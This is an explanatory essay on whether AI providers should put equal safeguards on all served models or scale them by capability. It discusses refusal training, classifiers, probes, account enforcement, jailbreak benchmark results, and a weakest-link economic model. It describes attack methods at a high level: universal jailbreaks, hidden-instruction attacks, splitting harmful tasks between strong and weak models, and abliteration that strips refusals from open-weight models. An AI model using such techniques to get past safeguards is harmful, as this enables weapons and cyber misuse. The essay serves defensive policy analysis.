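# Must an AI provider safeguard every model it serves, or only the most capable?

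## What does an AI provider serve, and what protects each model?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, programs that write text and computer code in response to a user's request. Each company runs many models at once. Its flagship is its most capable generally available model. The company also runs faster and cheaper models, older releases that customers still depend on, and special versions for approved specialists. Some of these models could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, so providers put safeguards (also called guardrails) around them. These include anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse requests or closing a user's account. Safeguards cost money and sometimes block innocent requests. Providers do not put the same ones on every model, and people disagree about whether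 they should.

For *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), NBC News asked several OpenAI models dangerous questions, adding a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's refusals. GPT-5, then the flagship, refused in all 20 tests. GPT-5-mini, a faster and cheaper model, complied 49% of the time, and o4-mini, an older model still available in ChatGPT, complied 93% of the time. Free users got GPT-5-mini without choosing it, because ChatGPT switched them to it after ten messages in five hours.

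Twenty tests are not many (a model that fails one time in twenty would still pass them all about a third of the time), but the gap to 49% is far too wide to be due to chance. The test doesn't show how useful the answers were. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten answers about bioweapons from another OpenAI model for NBC. She found individual steps that looked correct, but they probably would not have worked as a complete set of instructions.

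The 2025 models are old by now, but OpenAI has since built a version of the step from a flagship to a weaker model into its products. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later generation, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex let users retry prompts on lower-capability models, to reduce the friction that safeguards cause for harmless users.

### What "every model" includes

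A model family is the set of models that one provider releases under one name or generation, in several sizes and at several prices. The GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI released on 9 July 2026, has three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper middle option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In a passage quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*, OpenAI explained that the number marks the generation and the names mark tiers of capability. Prices within a family can differ widely. When the GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna followed in September, Luna cost a twentieth as much as Sol for the same amount of text, at the standard prices in OpenAI's *Changelog*.

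Older model families usually stay available for a while after new ones are released. In November 2026, with GPT-6 on sale, developers could still send requests to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3, which OpenAI plans to switch off on 11 December, and to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it plans to switch off on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns has more than thirty entries, including speech and image models. The company promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster retirement. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model past its shutdown date.

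Several of those names cover more than one model. Developers who use GPT-4o, for example, can choose between a version dated August 2024 and one dated November 2024. Providers leave dated versions unchanged so that their customers' software does not suddenly behave differently. As a result, the refusals trained into a version do not change after its release, and any later repair has to come from outside the model.

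Providers also serve fine-tuned versions, which customers make by training a provider's model further on their own data. OpenAI is winding down this service, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Existing fine-tuned versions will keep running as long as their base model does.

Special-access variants are for people the company has vetted, and have more dangerous abilities or fewer blocks. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Cyber for security work such as authorised penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's system to find its weaknesses. Customers need separate approval to use the model. GPT-6 Rosalind is a similar variant for approved life-science organisations.

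All of these are served models, meaning models that outsiders can access on the provider's own systems. The term excludes open models, which anyone can download and run elsewhere. A company has far less control over a model once other people have copies of it. NBC's prompt worked on two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in 243 of 250 attempts.

One name can refer to two models in the same month. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a new version of Sol for paying users' chats, and made a new version of Luna the default for free users. These versions were for ordinary ChatGPT chats, while Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode kept the July versions, so a subscriber who moved from a chat to Codex switched from one Sol to another. The accompanying system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the models by month and specifies that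 the August models "do not replace" the July ones. Terra had no August version, so the three names covered five models. Developers could also use the label "chat-latest", which OpenAI repointed that same day to the newest model in ChatGPT, while the ordinary Sol label stayed available.

OpenAI put the same safeguards around both versions, but their trained refusals did not score the same when it tested them without the outer protections (1 is a perfect score):

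| Test of trained refusals | Sol, July | Sol, August |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe misuse | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| Biology, dual-use (peaceful or harmful) | 0.911 | 0.945 |
| Cybersecurity, prompts from real traffic | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| Cybersecurity, synthetic prompts | 0.998 | 0.982 |

The differences are small but go in both directions, and OpenAI describes the biology results as on par. An outside tester who reports a finding about "GPT-5.6 Sol" needs to say which product it came from.

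### The layers of protection

OpenAI protects GPT-5.6 with several layers of safeguards. The innermost is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to turn down harmful requests, including disguised ones. For biology, OpenAI used a mixture of real and synthetic examples built around threat scenarios. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so every model has its own refusal behavior, which needs its own tests. OpenAI keeps this training separate from the training of the outer layers. If both learned from the same material, they might share blind spots, and the same trick would tend to beat both.

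Checks outside the model screen requests and answers using classifiers, which are separate programs, usually smaller than the model they protect, that label requests or answers as allowed or not. GPT-5.6 has two tiers of these checks. A fast classifier scans the messages in every conversation and decides only whether they concern a sensitive subject, either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Anything it flags goes to a slower model that reasons about the case, classifies the answer by type of threat, and blocks it if the risk is high. On test cases that OpenAI made deliberately hard, the two tiers together caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the cybersecurity material.

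A check that works on text depends little on which model wrote it, so a provider can use the same check for many models. OpenAI runs the two-tier system on Sol, Terra and Luna, and part of the first tier is an updated version of classifiers it already used for GPT-5.5 and earlier releases. Anthropic (2026) likewise released its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had used for the larger Claude Opus 5.

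Probes are harder to share between models. A probe, or activation classifier, is a lightweight classifier that runs on the model's activations, the internal signals produced as it computes an answer. OpenAI introduced probes with GPT-5.6, for Sol and Terra. When the signals suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the answer ends there; otherwise the text resumes. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune probes separately for each one and can't simply reuse Sol's probe on GPT-4o.

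Some misuse only becomes visible over time, as when a person spreads a project over many requests that each look harmless. OpenAI has automated systems that search for such patterns across conversations. In principle, this monitoring can cover every model a provider serves. If a person fails to get help from Sol and then tries Luna, the company has records of both attempts and can detect the pattern if it links them.

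The outermost layer is account enforcement. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It can then apply stricter blocking, cut off access to the most sensitive abilities, or suspend or ban the account. A ban applies to the user, so it can cover every model at once. It is less precise when the account belongs to a business with thousands of customers, so OpenAI lets developers attach an end-user identifier to each request. OpenAI can then act against one person without affecting the other customers. The company admits that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and will affect some legitimate security researchers. It partly addresses this through trusted access, which lifts some of the blocks for verified users but keeps the monitoring on.

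Developers are unlikely to retrain an old model, so its own refusals will probably not improve. The provider can still add better text classifiers and account checks around it at any time.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Arguments about which model needs which layer of protection often go wrong because "safe" can mean two things. It can describe how a model behaves by default, when people ask ordinary or awkward things without trying to trick it. It can also describe how hard the model is to misuse, meaning how much effort a determined person needs to get harmful help from it.

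OpenAI tests a model's default behaviour separately from its resistance to misuse. The default-behaviour tests use conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use, on subjects such as self-harm, hate and extremism, and count the answers that stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI ran these tests on the August models at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use them that way. The misuse tests simulate attackers who probe, adapt and escalate over many turns, and report a worst-case score. Both kinds of test run on the model without its production safeguards, so neither measures what users of the finished product would encounter.

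NBC's reporters asked questions that would normally trigger a refusal, and an added prompt changed the outcome. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were reasonably safe without that prompt but badly unsafe with it.

Anthropic's figures for October 2026 show a similar pattern, in which a small model can match a larger one at refusing plain harmful requests and still be easier to attack. Working as a coding agent, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful requests and the much more capable Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%, which is close to a tie on a set of 61 requests. On a test of hidden instructions, where an attacker plants commands in a web page or email that the model will read, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. The attacker in this test is working against the user, so the result is only a rough stand-in for misuse by the user.

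For the gravest harms, OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways past the safeguards that work on most harmful requests in a field. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Without a universal jailbreak, the attacker would need a new one for each exchange, which would take much more effort and lower the quality of the work.

OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time searching for such jailbreaks automatically, and tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after repairs, though the 0% applies only to this attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity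 in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expects to find more like them. The institute had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policies and access to the monitor's reasoning.

### Full coverage and proportionate protection

Full coverage means that every served model gets the same protection as the flagship, whatever its size or age. The weakest-link argument for full coverage is that attackers choose the easiest target, so the least protected model determines how safe the provider is overall.

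Proportionate protection means a provider matches each model's safeguards to the dangerous things that model can do. OpenAI takes this position for GPT-5.6, whose safeguards it describes as "adapted to each model's capability profile".

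## Is a provider only as safe as its least protected model?

People who answer yes usually argue that someone seeking dangerous help can easily switch to any other available model. A developer can do this by editing one word of a request, and a ChatGPT user can pick another model from a menu. So if a company safeguards only its flagship, they argue, misuse will move to its other models, and the public will be about as exposed as before.

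The first two steps are hard to dispute. The conclusion also assumes that the model an attacker ends up with is about as useful as the one they tried first. That may be roughly true when both models are flagships, but it often isn't when the attacker moves from a flagship to a model at a twentieth of its price. Much of the disagreement over full coverage is about how often the assumption fails.

### A wall with a low point

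The idea is older than language models. A public good, such as flood defences, benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it. Economists used to assume that the amount a community gets is the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides.

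In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied this idea to computer systems. He describes a city wall of uneven height, where the defence is only as good as the lowest point, so extra height anywhere else is wasted.

His formulas fit a single company with small changes. Suppose the company puts effort x₁, x₂ and so on into protecting its n models, and a unit of effort on model i costs cᵢ. Avoiding a disaster is worth V to the company, and P(x) is the chance of avoiding it, which rises with x but ever more slowly. If the weakest link decides, the company wants the largest possible value of

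V × P(min(x₁, …, xₙ)) − (c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ).

Effort above the minimum costs money and changes nothing, so every model should get the same effort x. The company should raise x until V × P′(x) = c₁ + … + cₙ, where P′(x) is the extra safety from a little more effort. That is the case for full coverage in one line, and it has an awkward side. Each extra model adds a cost on the right while V stays put, so the more models a company serves, the lower the level of protection it pays to give them all. Under a strict weakest-link rule, retiring an old model is a safety measure in its own right. (Shared text classifiers soften this, since the company doesn't pay for them afresh with each model.)

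The wall is a good analogy only if every stretch protects the same city. With AI models, what an attacker gets depends on which model's safeguards fail. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's rule as the extreme case of "weaker-link" goods, where the low contributions matter most but the higher ones still count. A company's set of models looks more like the general case than the extreme one.

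Varian also adds an attacker who spends effort. If the attacker has less to gain for their effort than the defender does, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter the attacker. In Varian's equations, that takes less effort when the defender has less to lose. The paper therefore contains a fair statement of proportionate protection as well as the case for full coverage.

### Four flagships under the same attacks

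The clearest recent evidence that attackers would benefit from trying several models comes from FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies the weakest-link argument to the whole industry. It argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models within reach.

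In the full study for *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four companies' flagship models in the summer of 2026. They collected 67 known tricks for getting past safeguards, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 ready-made attacks. A program put together 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The researchers used the attacks to make dangerous requests in five fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. They first tried every attack on a small sample of requests, then ran only the promising ones on the full set.

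An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in at least one field. An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found it compliant, on topic and reasonably complete.

| Flagship | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
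| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The dollar figures cover only the random search and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, calculated from attacks that all failed. A thousand random attacks could all fail even if the true success rate were about three in a thousand, so a longer search might succeed. FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to a model's answers and cost more but work better against strong defences. The UK AI Security Institute did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, though it had more help than a real attacker would have.

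The counts for the two weaker models are, if anything, too low. When people checked a sample of the automated grading, they found it had missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so the table measures willingness to help and is little guide to the quality of the help.

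A user can switch between one company's models even more easily than between different companies' models, because switching doesn't require a new account. But FAR.AI tested flagships, which are close enough in ability that an attacker loses little by moving from Claude to Grok. The weakest-link argument works best when models are this similar, and a single company's models are not so closely matched.

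FAR.AI did test some older releases. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, which should reassure Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers, though the companies' newer flagships had only just succeeded these models. Grok 4.3 was about as weak as Grok 4.5. Over one generation, a model's developer seems to matter more than its age.

The study included none of the small, cheap models, where one would expect a bigger gap. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports a separate test of hidden instructions, with success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. But small models aren't always weak. F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, publishes a regular ranking. Its August 2026 edition (F5 Labs, 2026) had Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, much as FAR.AI did.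 A later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has the small Claude Haiku 5.5 in second place and Grok 4.7 in third. A company has to test its models to find the weakest, and should expect the answer to change.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports jailbreaks in every system tested, though for some models the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. General ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. The improvement came from engineering work, which a company can do for a small model as well as for a large one.

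If the whole industry were only as safe as its least protected company, no company would gain by doing more than that one, and the defenders in Varian's model do simply match the lowest effort. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people in laboratory experiments behave much as the theory predicts. FAR.AI's results don't fit this prediction well, because Anthropic and OpenAI put more than a year of work into layered safeguards while rivals did much less. Presumably they expect to answer for their own models, in court and in the press, whatever other companies do. That gives a company a reason to care about the weakest model it serves even when a competitor serves a weaker one.

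FAR.AI wants a common minimum. Under its Minimal Standard, no known or easily found attack of the kinds it tested should reliably get dangerous help from a frontier model. Varian's analysis of liability also supports a minimum. When security depends on the weakest link, making people pay for every failure doesn't generally produce the right effort, so a court has to set a level of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it. But FAR.AI wrote its standard for frontier models, which leaves open what a company must do to safeguard its small ones.

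### Chance times harm

A small calculation helps to separate what is right in the weakest-link argument from what isn't. Let the risk from a model be the chance of getting past its safeguards, multiplied by the harm the model then enables. Here are three invented models, with harm in arbitrary units:

| Model | Chance of getting past the safeguards | Harm then enabled | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
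| Small model | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Very weak model | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The small model and the very weak model tie for the worst safeguards, but the small model poses the company's greatest risk because its product is the largest. It is ten times as risky as the very weak model, which poses the least risk.

If all three models enabled the same harm, ranking them by risk would give the same order as ranking them by the chance of harm, and the least protected model would pose the greatest risk. The weakest-link argument therefore holds in this special case, and FAR.AI's four flagship models come fairly close to it.

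Suppose the company has some money to spend. Halving the chance of a break at the flagship could take a great deal of work, and it would lower that model's risk from 1 to 0.5 but leave the worst exposure, the small model's, at 5. Cutting the small model's chance of a break from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower its risk to 1, level with the flagship's. Full coverage would cut the chance to 0.01 on all three models, for risks of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The worst exposure would then be 1, the same as after the cheaper repair to the small model alone.

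That comparison makes the cheaper repair look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that every attacker picks the most rewarding model, when some will use whatever is in front of them. If attackers spread evenly across the models, the sum of the risks is a better guide, and it is 1.11 with full coverage and 2.5 with the repair. Both kinds of attacker probably exist, since ChatGPT can quietly switch free users to a smaller model they didn't choose. The case for full coverage is stronger when attackers are careless than when they are calculating, which is odd because the weakest-link argument usually assumes calculating attackers.

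Putting real numbers into the formula is difficult, but the chance of a break has at least been measured. The security company Gray Swan tests new models with attacks that seek help with chemical weapons, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt were independent, they would have an even chance of a break after about 50 tries at GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 at Gemini 4 Neon. A company that closes accounts after a handful of flagged attempts therefore lowers the chance of a break on all its models without changing the models themselves.

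The harm is much harder to estimate. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), from the research institute RAND, Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology there, explains that nobody can easily test the whole path from a chatbot's answer to an attack, so researchers rely on tests of parts of it. This difficulty matters more for proportionate protection than for full coverage. If a company estimates the small model's harm at 1 when it is really 10, it will leave its greatest risk poorly protected and believe it has done the right thing. A company that protects every model equally wastes money on some of them but doesn't need the estimate.

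The industry is working towards a similar calculation. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, raters score each jailbreak from zero to three on four points: how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first two make up severity and the last two likelihood. The Forum adds the scores, whereas the formula above multiplies them, but the score for gain in ability caps the others, which has much the same effect. A jailbreak that gives an attacker no new ability gets a low rating however easy it is to use or find. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

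### Splitting the work between models

The calculation considers each model separately, but an attacker can combine them. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested what happens when one person uses a capable model that refuses harmful requests together with a weak model that doesn't. Many harmful tasks can be split into a hard part that is harmless on its own and an easy part that is harmful. The attacker gives the hard part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one. The strong model receives only harmless requests, so the attacker doesn't have to get past its safeguards.

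The strong models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest. The weak models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. One test, run over 300 cases, required a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2% of cases by itself and Opus in none, but together they succeeded in 43%. In another test, with 130 hacking tasks, Mistral's Mixtral succeeded in 11% by itself and Opus in under 2%, but Mixtral with help from Opus succeeded in 22%.

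Splitting up a task might help even with only one model, so Jones and colleagues also had each model do both parts. That raised Llama 2 70B only to about 3% on the first test. Mixtral did worse on both tests, falling from 25% to 16% on the first and from 11% to about 9% on the second, so the gains came from combining models. The models are now outdated. Opus, one of the models under test, wrote the tasks for both experiments, and GPT-4 graded the answers. The exact percentages don't mean much today, but a jump from 3% to 43% is hard to attribute to sloppy grading.

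Llama 2 70B reached 39% with help from Haiku, the smallest Claude model, and 43% with help from Opus, the flagship. Haiku provided most of the benefit that Opus did, so a company worried about people combining models can't consider only its flagship.

The pairings in which one company served both models helped the attacker very little. When Haiku did the harmful part and Opus the innocent part, they succeeded in 4% of the security-flaw cases and 13% of the hacking tasks. Haiku alone succeeded in 11% of the hacking tasks, a difference well within the margin of error. In the security-flaw test, at least, the pairing rarely succeeded because Haiku nearly always refused.

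The pairs that did well all relied on an open-weight model from another company. Even if Anthropic had put its best safeguards on every model it served, the 43% figure would have been the same.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a follow-up in which a small, weak open-weight model breaks a dangerous question into innocent-looking ones, sends them to the strong model and assembles the replies. Compared with asking the strong model directly, this helped the attacker modestly on cybersecurity questions and more on biology.

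Refusals do little to prevent this because each request is harmless, but a company's records may help more. If both halves of a project pass through one company's models, the company has a record of the whole project and can look for the pattern, as OpenAI's monitoring does across conversations. If the harmful half runs on the attacker's own computer, the company sees only innocent questions. Account monitoring should therefore work better against combinations of a company's own models than against mixtures like those in the 2024 study. It will still miss a careful person who spreads the work over accounts that the company can't connect.

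Monitoring also weakens one step of the weakest-link argument, the claim that an attacker loses nothing by switching models. FAR.AI describes an attacker's search as a race to find a model they can break before they give up or get noticed. If they switch from Sol to Luna, the company still has a record of their failed attempts, which another company would not have. Switching within a company is therefore easier but riskier for the attacker than switching companies, provided that the company monitors all its models and not just the flagship.

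### What anyone can download

Free models without safeguards made the 2024 combinations possible, and they also support a broader objection. The objection is that a company achieves little by safeguarding its small and old models if anyone Luna refuses can download an equally capable model that never refuses.

Many models without working safeguards are available. A technique called abliteration edits a model's parameters to remove its ability to refuse. In a Financial Times investigation, published as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reporters did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware. The creator of the free tool they used told them that people had made over 3,500 altered models with it, and that users had downloaded models made this way 13 million times. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models,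 listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (August 2026) reports that university researchers and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the safeguards of every one.

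Guerra's team at RAND found the open-weight models it evaluated "quite comparable" in ability to frontier models, and their safeguards trivial and cheap to remove. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) put open-weight models a few months behind closed ones, while the Financial Times put them six to twelve months behind.

The objection is that a company should count only the harm a model enables beyond what a free download would, which is uplift in the strict sense. The Frontier Model Forum's draft similarly gives a jailbreak a score of zero for ability gained if existing models or tools would serve the attacker as well. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that the best open-weight model enables a harm of 6. The small model then adds 4, for a risk of 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the flagship adds 94, for a risk of 0.01 × 94 = 0.94, so the small model is still the company's largest risk. If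 open-weight models improve enough to enable a harm of 10, the small model adds nothing, and the flagship becomes the largest risk, at 0.9.

So the objection can apply to some models but not others. It also gets stronger over time, because free models improve while an old model stays the same. Likewise, the same jailbreak could score lower on the Forum's scale in 2028 than in 2026.

One of several replies with some force is that the objection also applies to the most capable models. If an open-weight model catches up with today's flagship next year, the same reasoning would let the company remove the flagship's safeguards. A defender of the objection can accept this and say that safeguards only ever delay misuse. But delay is valuable if governments and hospitals use it to prepare, and a company that accepts this for its flagship can't dismiss the value of delay for its other models.

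The objection also assumes that an attacker knows about abliterated models and is willing to find one. Some people who have turned to AI for help with violence did not fit that description. Timm and colleagues point to lone attackers who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and one of their sources concerns a Florida lawsuit which claims that ChatGPT aided mass shooters. Open-weight models existed by then, but people in a hurry or a rage may just use the app they already have.

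The head of the company that worked with the Financial Times told Michigan Public that anyone with a $400 laptop can now run the abliteration tools. That is fair for small models, but the most capable open-weight models need far more memory than a cheap laptop has. So an attacker has to rent computers or use a weaker model, and neither will stop a well-organised group.

Guerra's reply applies however easy the download is. Information is one early step towards a biological weapon. The attacker still has to get materials, make and test the agent, and release it, and she argues for obstacles at every stage, including screening of DNA orders and early detection. On this view, a safeguard that only slows people down is worth having if it adds to other obstacles. But if most attackers fail at the later steps, an unguarded small model also matters less, and a company might do more good by paying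 for DNA screening than by perfecting the refusals of a model it will retire in January.

A provider that hosts a model can also monitor how people use it. When people run a model on their own machines, nobody can see what they do or close their account, and Casper says this is why people who make sexual images of children prefer open models. A company that refuses a dangerous request learns who made it. If the company only bans that person, they may continue where nobody is monitoring them, so the strength of this reply depends on what else the company does.

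Finally, one can accept that open-weight models are the least protected and try to make them safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes banning them outright but wants mandatory safety testing for all models, as Defense One (2026) reported in August. Testing could keep the most dangerous ones from release. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company already holds back versions it judges a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. It is harder to make a released model resist tampering. Casper credits careful selection of training data with roughly a tenfold improvement, but current methods still withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining. For at least the next few years, companies should assume that free models without safeguards will exist and keep getting better.

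The objection is therefore a good argument against expensive safeguards meant to stop skilled attackers from misusing models that open-weight releases have clearly overtaken, but a much weaker one against cheap safeguards that stop impulsive attackers. It also assumes that open-weight models are at least as capable of dangerous tasks as the company's own. The company can check this by giving the same tasks to its model with the safeguards off and to the best open-weight model with its refusals removed. If the company's model does better, the free alternative doesn't justify leaving it unprotected.

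## Are smaller and older models capable enough to be dangerous?

Companies run these tests before releasing a model, mainly to decide how much protection it needs. In October 2025 Anthropic concluded that its new small model needed less protection than its larger ones. Nine months later OpenAI put its cheapest new model in the same risk category as its flagship.

### How a company decides

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own framework calls for stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or do the whole engineering job without human help. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting flaws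 that matter in practice. It is Critical if it could build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance.

The direct test of the biology threshold would be to watch novices work in a laboratory with and without the model. That is slow, so OpenAI relies mostly on substitutes. It assumes that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how for working out why an experiment failed. For GPT-5.6 it ran four tests of that skill and compared the scores with those of human experts:

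| Test | Experts' mark | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists) | 55.5% (Sol) |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 43.5% (Sol) |
| Unwritten know-how, 60 questions | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 84.1% (Terra) |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 scientists) | 48.0% (Sol) |

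The best scores beat the experts' mark on three of the four tests, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three are saturated, meaning that recent models all score too well for the test to distinguish between them. The older GPT-5.5 scored higher than any of the new models on both the know-how test and the unpublished protocols. OpenAI still treated all three new models as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies might change its mind. In 2025, it likewise classified the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High while admitting that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm.

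A model that refuses to answer these tests looks less capable than it is. Anthropic therefore also tests "helpful-only" versions, which it has not trained to refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested Sol for OpenAI with the biology filters switched off. OpenAI scores the know-how test twice, the second time counting every refusal as a correct answer. This correction can decide whether a model passes the 80% mark. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% without it and 83.8% with it.

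Precaution makes sense here because if OpenAI wrongly labels a model High, some biologists are needlessly blocked, while failing to label a dangerous model High could do much more harm. But the label becomes less informative when it covers both the cheapest and the most expensive model. A company then needs finer measurements to decide whether the two need the same safeguards.

### Claude Haiku 4.5

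At the time, Anthropic used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own protections. The ASL-3 protections were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological weapons. Anthropic's larger models in autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had ASL-3 protections, while its small, fast model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the lighter ASL-2 protections.

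Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 explains the decision. Because the model was small, Anthropic ran automated "rule-out" tests, which only had to confirm that it stayed well below the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic held no trials with human participants and no sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. It also skipped the usual testing by government partners because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. Anthropic tested several versions, some of them helpful-only, and reported the results of whichever version scored highest on most tests.

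The main comparison was with Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-size model that Anthropic had released under ASL-2 in May 2025:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Reading scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task, first version | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task, second version | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 32 | 15 | 22 |
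| Hard programming problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |

Haiku 4.5 was clearly better on the first long virology task, though it still scored below Opus 4.1, which got 0.85. Anthropic attributed the better result mostly to the part of the task that involved designing genetic sequences. Haiku did very badly on the same part of the second task, so Anthropic concluded that it wasn't reliably good at such work. Anthropic also ran the tests for the next level up, ASL-4, and Haiku scored below Sonnet 4 on all of them.

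Anthropic's argument is that if Sonnet 4 was safe enough with ASL-2 safeguards, and Haiku 4.5 is mostly no better at biology, then Haiku 4.5 is safe enough too. This is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the earlier decision, and if Anthropic misjudged Sonnet 4, it would have repeated the mistake with Haiku 4.5. Automated tests also can't measure how much a model would help a real person.

How a company judges the virology score also depends heavily on where it sets its threshold. Haiku's 0.32 is just above the 31% mark that OpenAI later used for what appears to be the same SecureBio test, though the comparison is loose because the two companies may have chosen different questions or graded them differently. Passing one of four tests wouldn't necessarily have led OpenAI to rate Haiku 4.5 High, but the model would not have been far below the expert mark on every test.

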